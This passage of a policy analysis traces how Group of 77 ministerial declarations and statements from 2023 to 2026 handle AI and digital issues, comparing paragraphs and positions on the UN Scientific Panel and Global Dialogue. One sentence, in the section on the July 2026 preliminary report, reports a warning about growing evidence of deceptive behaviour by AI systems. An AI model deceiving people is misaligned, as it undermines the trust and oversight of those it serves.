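| List of digital issues | 52 | 55 | Fairness, local innovation and privacy added |
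| Taxing the digital economy | 86 | – | Removed |
| Science strategies and digital literacy | 113 | 134 | None |
| Science and communications technology for development | 114 | 135 | None |
| Terms of technology transfer | 115, 117 | 136 | Repetition removed |
| Capacity building | 116 | 138 | None |
| Technology Facilitation Mechanism and broadband | 118 | 139 | Warning on broadband corrected |
| Racism spread online | 222 | 256 | None |
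| Cyberspace | 251 | 286 | None |
| Technology Bank | 288 | 329 | Opening of headquarters removed |
| Connectivity and data in landlocked countries | 294, 295 | 336, 337 | Programme names updated |
| Data hub for small island states | – | 346 | New |
| Digital divides in middle-income countries | 310 | 358 | None |

The ministers' list of urgent actions in paragraph 70 of the 2024 declaration also included more investment in technology and skills (70(l)), national statistical systems (70(o)), and digital infrastructure, connectivity and training (70(p)).

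The declaration dropped the pandemic paragraphs, including a clause on children's privacy in online learning. It added "protection of privacy and personal data" to the list in paragraph 55, so it still addresses privacy in general, but no longer children's privacy specifically.

In 2023 the ministers called for faster technology transfer twice. In paragraph 115 they said only that it should be faster and on favourable terms, and in paragraph 117 they said that developed countries should speed it up. In 2024 the drafters kept only the first version, which doesn't name developed countries. They were probably deleting a repetition, since the ministers still asked developed countries for technology transfer in paragraph 24 of the 2024 declaration.

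The declaration also corrects the garbled 2019 warning about slow broadband, which now refers to "digital connectivity as a development tool".

### UN negotiations or public attention?

Mentions of AI rose from two in the 2023 declaration to eight in the 2024 declaration, while the number of paragraphs rose by only 18 per cent. The ministers may have been responding to UN negotiations, or to the public attention that AI had attracted since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

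The timing suggests that the negotiations influenced the declarations more than ChatGPT did. AI was already on the Group's list two months before ChatGPT came out. In September 2023, ten months after the release, the ministers left the list unchanged and added only the line on joint research. The larger change came in 2024, after the General Assembly had adopted its two resolutions and while member states were finishing the compact.

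Timing alone cannot settle the question. The ministers took more than two years to mention the Secretary-General's digital roadmap, so the 2024 paragraphs could be a late response to the excitement of 2023. Their content is better evidence. If the ministers had been reacting to the public debate, they would probably have mentioned some of its subjects, such as chatbots, jobs or the dangers of advanced AI. Instead, paragraph 57 opens with a UN resolution, shares that resolution's main theme of capacity building, and ends with the UN's role in governance. Paragraph 56 covers data governance, which was also a subject of the compact.

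Public attention may still have mattered indirectly, by giving the United States and China a reason to bring AI to the General Assembly. The declarations cannot show whether it did, but the ministers wrote at length about AI only once there was a UN text on it to welcome.

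## The 2025 declaration and the Group's positions in UN talks on AI

The ministers of the Group of 77 met in New York on 24 September 2025, with Iraq as chair. Four weeks earlier, the General Assembly had adopted the terms for two new UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A meeting to launch the Dialogue followed on 25 September. The ministers' declaration mentions AI fifteen times in eight paragraphs (61 to 64, 67, 68, 70 and 90), up from eight times in five paragraphs the year before. Iraq's ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General on 1 October, and it became UN document A/80/422.

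### The digital paragraphs one by one

Most of the digital paragraphs now form one block, from 60 to 72. The 2025 declaration adds four, changes two and copies the rest from the 2024 declaration.

| 2025 | 2024 | Subject | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | Digital cooperation and universal connectivity | None |
| 61 | 55 | List of digital issues, including AI | Ethical use of emerging technologies added |
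| 62 | 56 | Data governance | None |
| 63 | 57 | AI capacity building and a say in AI governance | None |
| 64 | – | Scientific Panel, Global Dialogue, safe AI | New |
| 65 | 58 | Investment in digital public infrastructure | None |
| 66 | 59 | Data flows between systems | None |
| 67 | 60 | Digital public goods, including AI models | None |
| 68 | – | Help from UN development agencies | New |
| 69 | 61 | Global Digital Compact | Brought up to date |
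| 70 | – | Promise and dangers of new technologies | New |
| 71 | – | Digital sovereignty | New |
| 72 | 64 | Unequal benefits of the digital economy | None |
| 78(p) | 70(p) | Investment in digital infrastructure and skills | None |
| 90 | 81 | Joint AI research among developing countries | None |

In paragraph 64 the ministers welcomed both new bodies. They described the Panel as multidisciplinary, with "balanced geographic representation", and the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. They wanted the discussions to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides.

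In the paragraph's last sentence, the ministers encouraged further efforts towards "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase also used in the American resolution of March 2024. They still did not name that resolution, although they again welcomed the Chinese one in paragraph 63. The phrase was common at the UN by 2025, so its use does not show that the Group had become more favourable to the American text.

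In paragraph 68, the ministers made their first request to UN agencies on AI. They encouraged the agencies to help countries, on request, with connectivity, digital skills, public infrastructure and "harnessing artificial intelligence". In paragraph 69, they welcomed work to implement the Global Digital Compact. A year earlier, they had "looked forward to" the Compact, although it already existed.

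Paragraph 70 is the first passage in the series to describe AI as a possible source of harm. The ministers wrote that AI, big data, cloud computing and quantum computing offered "immense potential" but might widen inequality, reinforce "structural dependencies" and erode "public policy space", meaning governments' freedom to choose their own policies. They were worried about developing countries' position in the world economy and did not mention accidents or criminal misuse of AI.

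In paragraph 71 the ministers "reiterated" the need to uphold "digital sovereignty", equity and the right to development. The digital paragraphs of the 2024 declaration contain no such principle, so "reiterated" makes the position seem older than the declarations show. They also wanted the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society to reflect the "diverse realities" of developing countries.

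### Requests and silences

In paragraph 63 the ministers repeated their 2024 requests for AI governance centred on the UN and for money, mainly from developed countries, to build AI capacity. They again left open whether the UN should make binding rules, and proposed no sum or fund. They did not mention the Secretary-General's earlier report on ways of paying for such work, though the Group welcomed it the next day at the launch of the Dialogue.

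The ministers made a general request for technology on "concessional and preferential terms" (150) but, as in 2024, did not apply it to AI. It is therefore unclear whether they expected cheaper licences for AI models, access to equipment or only technical advice.

The ministers kept the two 2024 paragraphs on data that were in tension, one on sharing its benefits (62) and one on its free flow (66). In paragraph 71 they added digital sovereignty without defining it, a term governments generally use for control over the data, networks and technology in their own territory. A member could therefore cite paragraph 66 to support sending data abroad and paragraph 71 to support keeping it at home.

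The ministers again wanted to protect freely adaptable AI models from monopolies (67), but did not ask any company or government to release one.

Several subjects that matter a great deal in AI policy are missing:

- **Computing power.** The ministers did not ask for access to chips or data centres. They mentioned cloud computing only as an example of a new technology (70).
- **Export restrictions.** No paragraph deals with controls on AI chips. In paragraph 424 the ministers rejected laws "with extraterritorial impact" and other coercive economic measures. A delegate could try to apply that to American chip controls, some of which cover goods made outside the United States, but the ministers did not make the connection.
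- **Military AI.** The declaration does not mention autonomous weapons or other military uses. The nearest passages concern the peaceful use of cyberspace (306) and principles on new technologies in counter-terrorism (113). The Group deals mainly with economic questions, and many of its members coordinate on disarmament through the Non-Aligned Movement instead, which may explain the gap.
- **Advanced systems.** Beyond the sentence on safe AI in paragraph 64 and the reference to ethical use in paragraph 61, the ministers wrote nothing about safety. They did not discuss testing powerful models, reporting incidents or losing control of an AI system.

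### What the August resolution gave the Group

The General Assembly adopted the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025. Costa Rica and Spain had led the talks, and Kenya had negotiated for the Group for eight months. In a statement to the Assembly, the Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus and listed its priorities, the most important of which was "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions". The Group had also wanted a meaningful role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies under a "strong intergovernmental framework".

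The resolution gave the Group two bodies inside the UN, a geographically balanced Panel and a forum open to every member state. The Group called the result balanced but did not say which of its other priorities it had won. It said it had shown "considerable flexibility", which in UN speeches usually means making concessions, and warned others not to mistake this for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities.

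The Group's later requests suggest that the August resolution did not give it everything it wanted. In September it was still asking for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" from the Dialogue, and in January 2026 for a strong intergovernmental foundation. These requests are weak evidence because delegations often repeat points they have already won. The evidence on funding is stronger. In July 2026 the Group was still asking governments to put voluntary financing options into operation, so the August resolution cannot have guaranteed funding for AI capacity building.

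### From the launch to the first consultations

At the launch of the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for more than its ministers had at their meeting the day before. It wanted cooperation on AI to include technology transfer, affordable finance and fair access to data. It also used two terms that the ministers had not, calling for developing countries to achieve "technological autonomy" and for AI to be "interpretable", meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results.

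The Group's October declaration to the UN trade and development conference (UNCTAD) is more cautious. The Group of 77 (2025) gave AI one sentence in 36 paragraphs, on its "ethical, equitable and inclusive" development and use (19). The ministers in Geneva wanted more investment in digital infrastructure and skills (12) and faster technology transfer on "favourable terms" (20), but left out the words "concessional and preferential". They called for a fair and non-discriminatory environment for science and technology as a whole, where the September declaration had made that call for AI. They did not name the Panel or the Dialogue. They went further than the foreign ministers on one point, asking for an "equal role" in shaping digital governance (18) where the September declaration has "meaningful participation".

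The first consultations on the Dialogue took place on 13 January 2026, the day before Iraq handed the Group's chair to Uruguay. The Group of 77 (2026) asked for finance, capacity building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries", so that developing countries could build their own AI capabilities. It also wanted an "intergovernmental focus" in the Dialogue's format, location and participation. Companies and civil society groups also take part in the Dialogue, but the Group wanted governments' priorities to be central to its outcomes.

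The January statement also reuses earlier wording. It welcomes the Dialogue in almost the same words as paragraph 64 of the ministers' declaration, and it repeats a longer passage on the benefits of AI from the August statement, with a new clause on AI capabilities at the end. The ministers had probably taken their description of the Dialogue from the August resolution, so the speechwriters may have copied it from the resolution rather than the declaration.

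### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that covers subjects from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a story by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He warned that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

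The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its agenda included AI divides and human oversight, and the Secretary-General named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Participants called for an inclusive governance system and a move from abstract ethics to practical work. Xinhua's account of the closing, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), consists of such appeals and mentions no new rules or funds.

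Uruguay spoke for the Group. In its statement, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and set out four areas for further work:

- making capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and research centres as well as training courses
- putting the voluntary financing options into operation
- using the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and give countries access to UN expertise
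- coordinating the Panel, the Dialogue and UN agencies more closely

The Group also listed computing capacity and energy among the disparities governments needed to address, which the ministers had not done in 2025. It supported human oversight, transparency and safeguards against bias, but insisted that countries receive "concrete support" to put these principles into practice.

The Group used the Panel's report selectively. It cited the findings that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise were highly concentrated, and that AI could reinforce inequality. It did not mention deceptive systems or catastrophic harm, although Bengio had stressed both when the report came out. Since the Group was drawing on the report, these omissions probably reflected its priorities rather than outdated wording.

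The table compares what the Group asked for in each text.

| Text | Money for AI capacity building | Technology transfer for AI | Computing capacity | Strong role for governments in the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 26 August 2025 | Capacity building, but no mention of money | No | No | Yes |
| Ministerial declaration, 24 September 2025 | Yes, especially from developed countries | Only for technology in general | No | No |
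| Statement, 25 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UNCTAD declaration, October 2025 | Only for digital investment in general | Only for technology in general | No | No |
| Statement, 13 January 2026 | Yes | Yes, especially from developed countries | No | Yes |
| Statement, July 2026 | Yes, through voluntary options | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The BRICS statement of the same week

The foreign ministers of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New York on 26 September 2025. According to *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025), by the South African government's news agency, SAnews, they wanted AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation by developing countries. They also stressed national sovereignty, data protection and fair access to resources. These positions are close to the Group's,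 which is unsurprising because most BRICS members belong to it or, like China, work with it.

The BRICS ministers and the Group's ministers differ most clearly over who should help developing countries. The BRICS ministers "looked forward to BRICS cooperation" to strengthen AI capacity in these countries, presenting their own members as a source of help. The Group's ministers supported joint research among developing countries (90) but looked first to developed countries for money (63). That request reflects the Group's wider membership, which includes many countries with little money or expertise to offer.

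### Do the declarations influence outcomes?

The Group's size is one reason to think it influenced the talks. Its 134 members make up more than two-thirds of the UN's membership, and other governments can hardly reach a consensus without them. A common text lets one country negotiate for all of them, as Kenya did in 2025. The ministers asked in 2024 for a say in AI governance at the UN, and a year later the UN had a Dialogue open to every member state and a Panel with geographic balance. Costa Rica, a member of the Group, held one of the two leading posts in the negotiations, and El Salvador, also a member, held one in the Dialogue.

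The order of events weakens this argument. Member states had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create both bodies, five days before the ministers adopted their 2024 declaration. The ministers welcomed the bodies only after the Assembly had settled their terms. The choice of Costa Rica and El Salvador is also weak evidence for the argument, because the UN often pairs a developed country with a developing one to lead negotiations. The ministers' statements on AI have mostly recorded what UN negotiators had already agreed.

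Critics could instead describe the declarations as a lowest common denominator. China builds some of the world's most capable AI models, while some members still lack reliable internet connections. India, Singapore and the Gulf states have growing AI industries. Vague wording makes it easier for all members to sign. China counts as a developing country at the UN, so the request in paragraph 63 does not single it out as a donor. "Structural dependencies" in paragraph 70 could mean reliance on American cloud companies or on Chinese equipment. Leaving out chip controls may suit members that want to buy American chips, even though China objects to the controls.

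But disagreement does not explain every omission from the declaration. The day after the ministers met, the Group asked for AI technology transfer, and in July 2026 it raised the subject of computing capacity. Such statements are made on behalf of all members, so the members were able to agree on a common position on these subjects. The drafters may have kept the 2024 paragraphs to save time. Disagreement is a more likely explanation for the omission of chip controls, which the Group did not mention in its later statements either.

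The declaration seems to give negotiators a minimum position to build on. It helps keep money and participation on the agenda, but nothing in these texts shows that it changed any clause of the August resolution.

The ministers adopted their next declaration on 25 September 2026. Paragraphs 17 and 18 repeat the 2025 text on UN staffing and poverty, including the grammatical slip "The Ministers further highlights". This shows that the drafters were still copying old text, but not what the AI paragraphs contain. If those paragraphs request computing capacity, that would suggest the ministers had adopted what their negotiators argued for in Geneva.
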